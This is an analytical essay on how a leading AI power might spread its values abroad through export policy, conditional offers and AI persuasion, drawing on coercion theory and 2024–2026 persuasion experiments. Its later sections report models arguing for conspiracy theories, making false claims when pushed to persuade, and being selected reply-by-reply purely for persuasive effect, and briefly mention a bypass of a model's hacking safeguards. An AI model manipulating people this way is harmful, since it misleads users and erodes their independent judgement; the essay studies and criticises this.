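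Many countries may adopt similar reforms without copying one another. Gunitsky illustrates this with an image from the sociologist Max Weber. When people in a street put up their umbrellas at the same moment, most are reacting to the rain, though a few may be following the others. In 1989 the shared cause was Moscow's decision to stop defending Eastern Europe's communist governments with troops. Protesters then took heart from one another's successes. The wave of reforms after 1918 is better evidence for the power of example. Gunitsky says it was mostly imitation, because the United States was largely unwilling to promote democracy directly.

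He made that point in Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (2019), a published discussion of his book. Another participant, Kyle Lascurettes, discussed the fascist wave. Germany recovered quickly from the Depression while many people blamed the slump on the American system, and fascism gained admirers abroad. Lascurettes notes that Germany never overtook the United States in power, and he asks whether the world may sometimes badly misjudge which system has succeeded. People could easily make the same mistake with AI. If the leading power's AI cures diseases and doubles incomes, people in the smaller country may credit that success to its marriage laws as well as its research. They would then have changed their values on poor evidence, even though nobody had interfered with them.

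Reforms that spread this way often don't last. Gunitsky compares them to a stock market bubble, because the pressure to reform peaks just after the shock and reaches countries that lack the conditions to sustain the change. Then foreign attention moves elsewhere, the coalitions that brought down the old rulers fall apart, and the surviving elites learn to resist. The democratic wave after 1918 collapsed completely, and the African wave after the fall of the Soviet Union partly collapsed.

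Four shocks are a small sample, and one is doubtful. On the index of national capability that Gunitsky uses, the Soviet Union scored higher than the United States in the mid-1980s, and most of the drop in its score came between 1990 and 1992, when communist governments were already collapsing. Lascurettes suggests that their collapse helped cause the Soviet decline. Gunitsky accepts that Soviet reforms at home may have started the process, but maintains that the effect on other countries was much the same as after earlier shocks.

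Wilson's failure to win over London and Paris fits Gunitsky's account and need not count against the power of example. Established governments resisted Wilson, while new states formed from ruined empires needed constitutions and modeled them on the winners'. The smaller country's elders are more like the established governments. Unless a crisis discredits them, the leading power's example will probably influence the young first and change the law much later, if at all.

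### Rules that spread through a large market

A large market can change what companies do abroad even if nobody there admires it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the European version the Brussels effect and explains it in her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). The EU sets a strict standard for products sold in Europe. Foreign companies meet it to sell there, and some then meet it everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper to maintain than two. Microsoft did so in 2018, when it extended the main rights in Europe's new data protection law to its consumer customers worldwide. Foreign governments may later pass similar laws, sometimes because companies that already comply want their local rivals to bear the same costs.

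Bradford thinks the Brussels effect needs a market too large for companies to give up, officials able to enforce the rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and it must be impractical for companies to make separate versions for different markets. Suppose a company earns €50 million a year in Europe, and following a rule costs it €10 million a year there and would cost another €20 million everywhere else. The company will stay in Europe, but it will follow the rule worldwide only if running two versions would cost more than €20 million a year.

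Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this reasoning to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), while the EU was still drafting its AI Act. They forecast that parts of the Act would spread through both companies' conduct and foreign laws. They thought large American technology companies were especially likely to change their conduct if they had systems that the Act would class as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Training a separate model for one market costs far more than changing an on-screen notice there.

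The EU's AI Act has had mixed results outside Europe so far. It came into force in August 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the accompanying code of practice, which commits them to assess severe risks from their most capable models. Since they sell largely the same models everywhere, people outside Europe benefit too. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their own safety frameworks in 2023, so the code may have done more to formalize existing practices than to create new ones. Meta refused to sign. In 2024 it had also withheld from the EU new models that handle both images and text, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. This shows that a company can keep a product out of Europe instead of changing it for everyone.

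The high-risk rules, for which the forecast expressed the most confidence, have had the least chance to have an effect. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to sixteen months. Other governments have also been hesitant. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes extra duties for "high-impact" systems, but its fines are far smaller than Europe's. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with tiers of risk in December 2024. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended, and Colorado postponed its 2024 law on high-risk systems before it took effect.

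Bradford replies to critics who call this regulatory imperialism that the EU only asks companies to follow European rules when they sell in Europe. That seems a fair answer as far as the companies are concerned, since they are free to leave. People elsewhere had no vote on rules that now shape the software they use, but they can still pass their own laws. A small country, however, could not create a Brussels effect of its own, because no AI company would redesign a model for a few million customers. The country has to take the models on offer or go without.

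### Supplying whole systems

The American AI Exports Program began with an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) quotes the order's stated aims of extending American leadership and making other countries less dependent on adversaries' AI. When applications opened in April 2026, the trade official William Kimmitt went further, saying he hoped the world's AI infrastructure would be built on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026).

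*What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, sets out the program's conditions for each group of companies. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should come from the United States, and Americans should own and control the companies that make the models. No group may use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A foreign company such as France's Mistral could supply the main model only by special exemption, and only in its home country.

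The US Department of Commerce had received 78 applications by July, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November it named 33 groups, which have 19 lead companies between them, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake (The Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*). Selection brings government support but no contracts. American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". Chosen packages also get faster export-licence reviews and priority referrals for federal finance, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The programme now calls its product "super intelligence", or SI.

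That same day the department widened the licensing that those reviews speed up. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a new rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to five more countries. *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, names them as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule is aimed at data centres that might supply computing power to companies from restricted countries. It also makes a quick review more valuable to buyers in countries such as Indonesia and Brazil, which GPPi expects the exports programme to court. GPPi is unsure whether Washington has a coherent plan, since promoting exports conflicts with controlling them, but it expects any administration with a lead to use access as "a carrot and stick".

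China competes for influence in poorer countries mainly on price. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026), of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that Chinese companies have the advantage in building AI infrastructure for developing countries, and that Chinese "smart cities" are spreading surveillance systems across the Global South. He gives no figures for how much these systems have changed politics in the countries that bought them. Huawei has also expanded in Europe and Latin America, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*. China's open-weight models are widely used abroad, and China leads a new World AI Cooperation Organization.

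A public service that runs on a foreign system becomes harder to switch to another supplier each year, whoever supplies it. Suppose the smaller country's health ministry uses the leading power's AI to read scans and schedule operations. Staff learn its procedures, records accumulate in its formats, and the ministry stops training people to do the work by hand. Changing supplier might cost $5 million in the first year and $200 million in the tenth. By then the ministry will accept any demand that costs it less than $200 million.

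European users suddenly lost access to two of Anthropic's AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos, in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* explains. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards against hacking. Two weeks later the government restored access to Mythos for "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).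 European customers had access again by 1 July, but the French research minister had already warned of a "kill switch", as IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reported.

The order had nothing to do with anyone's values, and at first it affected Americans as much as foreigners. But it showed that the American government could halt part of the work of European laboratories within hours, without their consent and on legal authority that Reddie considers unsettled. By Pettit's reasoning, the laboratories were already subject to that power in May, when the government was not using it. The EU had just proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act so that its access to important AI would not depend on the discretion of foreign states, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026).

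Solicitors Journal compares the episode with American controls on encryption in the 1990s, which failed because the software was soon available everywhere. Anthropic could withdraw its models because customers use them over the internet and never hold a copy. An open-weight model can run on the buyer's own computers, where its maker cannot switch it off. A Chinese model of that kind might carry values that the smaller country's people dislike more, yet give its maker less power over them, provided they can manage without new versions or replacement chips.

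### Three models of how values might follow technology

Drexel finds three ideas in Washington about how American values could win out through AI. The most popular, which he calls breakaway dominance, is that if America builds the best AI, its values will follow, as British law and language followed the steam engine. He thinks a lasting lead is unlikely, because Chinese laboratories are only months behind American ones and operate at a fraction of the cost. He also notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years. But his doubts are about a lead over China, and a country a few months ahead of China could still be ten years ahead of the smaller country in the example.

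Encoded values are a moral outlook that designers build into a technology and then work to spread. China does this deliberately by legally requiring AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". Drexel thinks the United States has no comparable vision and that American AI may even erode American values, for instance through deepfakes and political manipulation. His main cautionary example is the internet. American engineers designed it to resist central control, but China rebuilt its own part into a system of censorship. He concludes that an exporter must keep working to spread its values, but the case also shows that a determined buyer can adopt the technology without them.

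Drexel uses the term "emergent control regimes" for rules that rival powers gradually come to share. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency and improved America's reputation. Drexel sees similar opportunities in military AI and genetics, and wants a national commission to work out what democratic AI should be for. He judges each model by what it would do for the United States. A small country might also prefer shared rules, but only if it helped write them.

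### A coalition that becomes harder to stay out of

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to treating AI as just another export. He expects it to become the main source of military and economic power and wants democracies to build a coalition around it. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment, coordinate safety rules and defend one another. They would also spread the benefits of AI, for example by harmonising the approval of new drugs. In return, they would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit others that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

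Amodei wants joining the coalition to become steadily more attractive and staying out less so. He also says that each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs. These aims are legally compatible, since a member could refuse a rule or leave without anyone sending troops. But the safeguards he has in mind cover police use of autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, which are core domestic matters. It is also unclear whether countries like the smaller one, which is outside the coalition but not an adversary, would have access to the supply chain. Amodei writes in one sentence that he would deny it to everyone outside the coalition, and in another that he would deny it only to adversaries.

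The closest precedent is probably the EU's expansion into Central and Eastern Europe. *Governance by Conditionality* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2004) found that candidate countries adopted EU rules mainly when membership was a credible reward, and that governments balked at reforms that threatened their hold on power. Hungary joined in 2004, and after 2010 its government weakened the independent courts and media that candidates had been expected to protect. By then the EU had given Hungary its best reward, membership. The smaller country's elders would lose power by reforming, so attraction alone might not persuade them. The coalition would then be tempted to make life outside the coalition worse.

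### Offers, threats and the baseline

Philosophers commonly distinguish offers from threats by asking what happens to a person who refuses. Refusing an offer leaves you no worse off than you would otherwise be, while defying a threat leaves you worse off. Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) takes "otherwise" to mean the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean either what a person predicts or what they are entitled to. Nozick imagines an owner who beats his slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does him a favour. This is an offer compared with what the slave predicts, but a threat compared with what he is owed. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick uses the one the recipient would prefer, so the owner is making a threat.

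Suppose a childhood disease kills 10,000 people a year in the smaller country, and the leading power's AI finds a cure that would cut this to 500. The leading power could offer the cure with no conditions. It could supply the cure only if the elders give up their veto over marriages. Or it could supply the cure freely for ten years, during which the country closes its old clinics for the disease, and then threaten to stop unless the elders give up the veto. Without the clinics, refusal would then mean 14,000 deaths a year.

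| What the leading power does | Deaths a year if the country refuses | Compared with what it predicted | If it is owed the cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers the cure freely | 10,000 | Offer | Gives what it owes |
| Supplies it only in return for reform | 10,000 | Offer | Threat |
| Supplies it for ten years, then demands reform | 14,000 | Threat | Threat |

The conditional cure is the hard case. If the doses cost almost nothing to make, many people would say that a rich country is wrong to let children die to get its way on marriage. Others would say that the leading power invented the cure and may set its terms. Alan Wertheimer argues in *Coercion* (1987) that a proposal coerces someone only if it threatens to do what its maker has no right to do and the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. A surgeon who tells a patient that he must lose a leg or die leaves him no reasonable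 choice, but does not coerce him. On this view, we have to know what the leading power owes before we can call its proposal coercive, which makes it hard to use coercion to explain what the power did wrong.

In the ten-year case, the leading power might answer that each shipment was a fresh gift. This defence would be stronger if it had said so at the start, because the country could then have kept its clinics. In a similar example from Nozick, a dealer who has always sold an addict drugs for $20 one day refuses to supply them unless the addict beats someone up. Nobody is entitled to illegal drugs, but Nozick still counts this as a threat because the addict had come to rely on the ordinary sale. For Pettit, the problem would begin as soon as the clinics closed, before any threat. The leading power could have avoided it by teaching the country to make the cure itself.

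Governments can also choose the baseline that makes them look best. The chip rule of November 2026 repealed an earlier one from the Biden administration, according to IT之家. The earlier rule would have capped chip sales to most countries, but the Trump administration had never enforced it. Brazil and Malaysia can be said to have gained compared with the repealed rule, although they lost something compared with what they could buy the month before.

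Amodei's plan contains both offers and threats. If coalition members share a new drug or chip only with each other, outsiders stay where they were, and they have a complaint only if they were owed a share. But cutting off chips that a country has bought for years takes away something it relied on. It also matters whether the condition the coalition sets is related to the benefit. A coalition that shares powerful chips only with governments that promise not to use them for repression is preventing misuse of its own technology. If it withheld cancer drugs until a smaller country changed its marriage law, it would be using patients as leverage on an unrelated question.

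Countries outside the coalition can also lose without anyone threatening them. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that Mexico sought a free trade agreement with the United States partly because Canada already had one and Mexico feared losing investment. Joining was better than staying out, but Mexico might have preferred that Canada and the United States had never made a deal. The smaller country could face the same choice as investors and skilled workers moved to coalition members. Even if the offer of membership was genuine, the country could accept it and still end up worse off than if the coalition had never existed.

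All of this treats the smaller country as one person. The elders would decide whether to refuse the cure, and the parents of sick children would live with the result. The young woman who needs the elders' consent to marry might welcome the pressure on them. But the leading power would be putting other people's children at risk to free her, and neither she nor their parents would have a say.

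## Persuasion by AI, and the values AI systems carry

The leading power could argue its case instead of attaching conditions to its medicines. It could give everyone in the smaller country a free AI model and instruct it to argue that adults should choose whom they marry. Anyone could disagree or end the conversation without losing anything. Pettit counts misrepresentation and manipulation as interference, but not honest argument. So we need to know whether the model would argue honestly, misrepresent or manipulate, and how far it could change what people think.

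### True sentences that mislead

Rational persuasion means giving someone reasons and leaving them to judge how good the reasons are. Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. Manipulation is harder to define, because it can work through true beliefs and ordinary emotions. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it in *Online Manipulation* (2019) as hidden influence that interferes with how someone decides, usually by exploiting a weakness. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines it by the manipulator's aim, which is to move someone away from what the manipulator sees as true beliefs, desires that follow good reasons, or emotions that fit the situation. On this account, a man who stirs up his brother's jealousy while thinking it groundless manipulates him, even if the brother can see what he is doing.

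Suppose a father in the smaller country learns from the leading power's model that girls stay at school longer and fewer wives are beaten where adults choose their own spouses. The model's answer omits that divorce is more common in those countries and that more old people live alone. Everything he has read is true, but he concludes that reform would have no downsides for his family. David Rand, who helped lead several of the main persuasion experiments, warned that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", according to AIhub.

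If the model's designers left out the costs so that the father would think there were none, they deceived him without telling a lie. If they only wanted him to pay more attention to the benefits, the two definitions of manipulation give different answers. Under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, the answer depends largely on what he thinks he is talking to. Nobody expects a defence lawyer to present the prosecution's case, so a one-sided model hides little if it introduces itself as the leading power's advocate, but it does hide something if he takes it for a neutral adviser. Under Noggle's definition, the answer depends on what the designers believe. If they think divorce rates matter and hope he won't consider them, they are manipulating him, and calling the model an advocate doesn't obviously excuse that. If they sincerely think the costs are trivial, they aren't manipulating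 him, even if he ends up poorly informed.

Noggle's test is awkward to apply to the model itself, which may have no view about what the father ought to believe. Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) avoids this difficulty. On his view, manipulators choose whatever method will work and do not care whether it shows the other person good reasons. That is a fairly good description of a machine built only to change minds.

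### How far a conversation changes people's minds

Early results suggested that AI persuasion might favour the truth. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and to discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered two months later. A fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) got a similar result when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the AI's reputation probably doesn't explain the effect.

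In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues found that when GPT-4o was told to argue for a conspiracy theory, it raised belief about as effectively as it lowered belief when arguing against one. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the theories, which gave the truth an advantage it otherwise lacked.

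Much larger experiments covered ordinary politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a typical one moved opinion 9.4 percentage points further than in a control group. Talking with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

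Hackenburg and colleagues then compared factors that might make a model more persuasive. Ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Training a model to persuade could add more. For each turn of the conversation, a small open model drafted at least twelve replies, a second model predicted how far each would shift the participant's opinion, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest prediction. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a much larger version of GPT-4o. By Klenk's definition, a system like this manipulates people even when everything it tells them is true, because it selects each reply purely for its effect.

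Supplying information worked better than using psychological techniques. Models told to give plenty of information moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But the same instruction made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. The share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers estimated that a model combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they disagreed at first, and that three in ten of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

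The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps a model pushed to produce many factual claims runs out of true ones. If so, a leading power could insist on accuracy and lose little influence where many true claims supported its case, though it would lose more where its case was weak.

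Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and by up to about four among people who had favoured the opponent (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Political advertising typically moves vote choice by less than one point. Effects were much larger for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which many voters presumably had weaker opinions to begin with. In all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims, although Lin's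 team had told every model to be factual. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the influence was not hidden in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense.

Comparisons with human persuaders used to give mixed results. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and attributed most of the disagreement among them to differences in the model, the design of the conversation and the subject. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring a message nor making it interactive made it clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Newer models have done better against people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language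 Models*, found that a conversation raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. This comparison somewhat favors the models, because the video lasted a minute at most while the conversations typically ran to seven turns.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer contest in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the AI that had beaten the debaters was used to coach them, the gap narrowed but did not close. The advantage disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person.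 At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false. The models also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

Much of this influence fades. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, and the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations.

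| What people discussed | Study | Share of the effect left | Time since the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024 | All of it | 2 months |
| British political issues | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 36–42% | 1 month |
| American presidential candidates | Lin and colleagues, 2025 | About a third | 1 month |
| British political issues | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 14% | 5 to 10 months |

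Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used real petitions to test AI persuasion on 14,779 British adults. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Supplying information about the issue was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get people to sign. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

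In the smaller country, a persuasive AI might therefore slightly weaken the majority's support for the elders and also lead the minority who already resent them to protest. Protests could start quickly and change the law before most people had changed their minds. This is partly guesswork, because nearly all of these experiments paid British or American volunteers to discuss subjects on which disagreement is safe. Nobody has tested AI persuasion on family law in a society where a person who changes their mind might lose their family.

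### Which values the models express

An AI model can also influence people without being told to persuade them. Researchers usually study a model's values by asking it questions from opinion surveys. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Yan Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models ten questions from international values surveys, on topics such as religion, abortion and respect for authority, and compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. All five models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country, the answers moved closer to that country's for 71 to 81 per cent of the countries and territories. A smaller country could therefore ask for answers that suit it, but people who do not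 know to ask will get the default.

Chinese and American models differ most clearly about politics. Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked a range of models to describe thousands of political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. Western and non-Western models gave different assessments of people involved in geopolitical conflicts, and the same model's assessment of a person could differ between Chinese and English. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, asked models from inside and outside China 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. Refusals can also shape opinion, because someone who never hears about a protest cannot form a view of it.

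Survey answers are an unreliable guide to how a model will behave in ordinary use. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed that models answered a popular political quiz differently depending on whether the researchers forced them to choose an option, and even on how they worded that instruction. The answers changed again when the models could reply freely. Still, the leanings are not pure noise. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, had models discuss 12 questions with one another, on subjects from climate change to taste in music. They could separate a model's pull towards its own default opinion from its tendencies to agree with whatever statement it was given and to stick to the opening speaker's position.

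### Influence nobody intends

A model's survey answers may not predict whether its essays are slanted or whether it influences anyone, so only experiments with users can show its effect on their opinions. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that had not been told to persuade. The 1,912 participants read about two episodes in American history, a general strike in 1919 and student protests in 1968. Those who read GPT-4o's ordinary summary had slightly more liberal opinions of the events afterward than those who read Wikipedia, according to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026). This difference doesn't show which source was slanted. The test was also narrow, since it covered only two episodes and both involved left-wing movements.

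Effects are larger when researchers deliberately bias the AI. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty, some with a writing assistant that offered biased endings to their sentences. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people with the assistant moved almost half a point towards its view on a five-point scale. People who never accepted a suggestion shifted as well. About three-quarters of users thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and warning them that the assistant could make mistakes did little to reduce the shift.

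Open conversation can work the same way. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* describes a University of Washington study in which 299 Republicans and Democrats discussed obscure issues with versions of ChatGPT that the researchers had slanted. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) reports that these chatbots often persuaded people by reframing the topic. For instance, a chatbot could turn a question about marriage law into one about individual rights or about the stability of families, and make only true statements in either case.

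*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found, in a study of 1,968 people, that GPT-4 could make people less sure of their political opinions but not more sure. If that holds more widely, an AI adviser could loosen people's attachment to the elders without attaching them much to anything else.

These findings change how the leading power should describe its actions, because value export includes foreseeable as well as deliberate influence. In 2022, a company that sold an AI tutor abroad could say it didn't know the tutor would affect pupils' opinions. After experiments like these, that excuse is much weaker if the company hasn't checked the tutor for a slant.

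### What companies tell their models to value

Some companies publish the values they want their models to have. Anthropic issued its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic trains its models to understand the constitution and uses it to write and grade training examples. OpenAI has published a Model Spec since 2024, which guides its researchers and the people who rate its models' answers. The constitution mostly gives reasons and relies on the model's judgement. The Model Spec ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, the business using the model or the individual user, and illustrates its rules with sample replies.

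| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Claude may use evidence, argument and relevant appeals to emotion, but may not exploit psychological weaknesses | The model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, or help anyone manipulate the political views of particular people or groups |
| True but one-sided answers | Technically true statements and selective emphasis can be forms of deception | Selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints can be forms of steering |
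| Contested political questions | Balanced information and neutral terms, with Claude usually keeping its opinions to itself | An objective point of view that describes the significant positions |
| Users' independence of mind | Encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude | Support users in exploring ideas and deciding for themselves |

Under both documents, it would be wrong for the adviser to tell the father only about the benefits of reform if he had asked an open question. Anthropic adds that, because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect a society far more than one person doing the same. This reason applies especially to a leading power.

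But both companies let customers ask for persuasion. Writing a one-sided essay on request isn't dishonest if everyone knows it's one-sided, and campaigners have long hired speechwriters. But the reader may not be the person who requested the essay. Chen and colleagues told models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to change participants' minds about immigration and the minimum wage, and in their first experiment the models complied in every conversation. A ministry in the leading power could presumably have done the same with voters in the smaller country.

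OpenAI's rule against political manipulation focuses on messages aimed at particular people or groups, and allows general persuasive writing. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the rule restricts the weaker technique. Personal tailoring added less than a point to the persuasive effect in every test, while an instruction to pack in information added more than two. Any customer can give that instruction, for any audience. There are other reasons to forbid targeting, such as privacy, but the rule would leave most of the persuasive power in place.

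Independence of mind is also a value, and not everyone in the smaller country shares it. Suppose a girl asks an AI tutor whether she should let the elders choose her husband, and the tutor sets out several views fairly and invites her to decide. The tutor has followed both companies' documents closely, but it has also treated the question as hers to answer, which the leading power believes and the elders deny. A tutor that told her to obey would be taking the elders' side. There may be no neutral answer, so even the most scrupulous AI model would export some values to a society organised around authority. That seems a much smaller intrusion than hiding evidence from her, but the leading power could not truthfully tell the elders that its tutor had no values.

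### When the listener can refuse

Someone who can walk away from an argument does not seem to be in the speaker's power. This is a good defence of a model that people visit to debate politics, but a weaker one for a model that helps a nurse write notes or a pupil finish an essay, because there is no separate political conversation for them to refuse. In the autocomplete experiments, rejecting the AI's suggestions was not enough to avoid their influence. A person would have had to stop using the tool altogether and lose its help with everything else.

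In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) hold that a system truly assists people only if it helps them advance their own plans and well-being. They treat domination as a separate failure from deception and coercion. An AI adviser that never lies to its users or threatens them could still leave them in its supplier's power, if they have no practical alternative and the supplier could start misleading them at any time.

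The political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished the power to make decisions, the power to set the agenda, and the power to shape what people believe and want. The last is hard to resist because its targets have no complaint, and *AIgemony* (Bahrami, 2025) applies this concern to AI. If an AI adviser has spent ten years influencing what people in the smaller country think about foreign technology, their vote to renew its contract is weaker evidence that they control it, since they may like the adviser because it taught them to rather than because it is good.

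Present evidence does not show that AI can do this. An effect that drops from 12.9 points to 1.9 within ten months leaves most people with most of their opinions. But the experiments measured one conversation, or a handful, and an adviser that people use every day is a different case. Suppose each conversation moves someone *d* points, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. If the effects simply add up, the total approaches

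*d* / (1 − *r*).

If a strong 10-point push were repeated every month, and 40 per cent of the effect survived until the next one, the total effect would level off at a little under 17 points. A daily nudge of half a point, which few people would notice, would reach the same level if its effect faded by 3 per cent a day. Whether real effects accumulate like this is unknown, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a question for future research. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, which covers several kinds of task, at least found that people who used a biased AI repeatedly became more biased themselves.

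If one AI model tells people in the smaller country that reform will help their daughters and another tells them that it will break up their families, the two may partly cancel out, and people will at least hear both cases. When one supplier advises most of a society, the same slant reaches almost everybody and nothing comparable opposes it. Equal access would not fix this because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, even when both sides of a contest can use the best models, whoever builds them can decide which positions the models will argue for. The reformers and the elders' supporters might both rent the leading power's AI and find that it argues better for one of them.

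A supplier can affect politics without meaning to. *Playing with the dials of belief* considers a well-meant change that makes AI assistants more soothing and hopeful in politically charged conversations. If the model had already learned in training to treat one community's anger as abusive, the change might quieten that community's complaints about the police while barely affecting other people's complaints about taxes. In the smaller country, the same change might calm the young people who resent the elders, even though nobody in the leading power had taken the elders' side. Outsiders can see little of how providers choose such settings or how often they change them.

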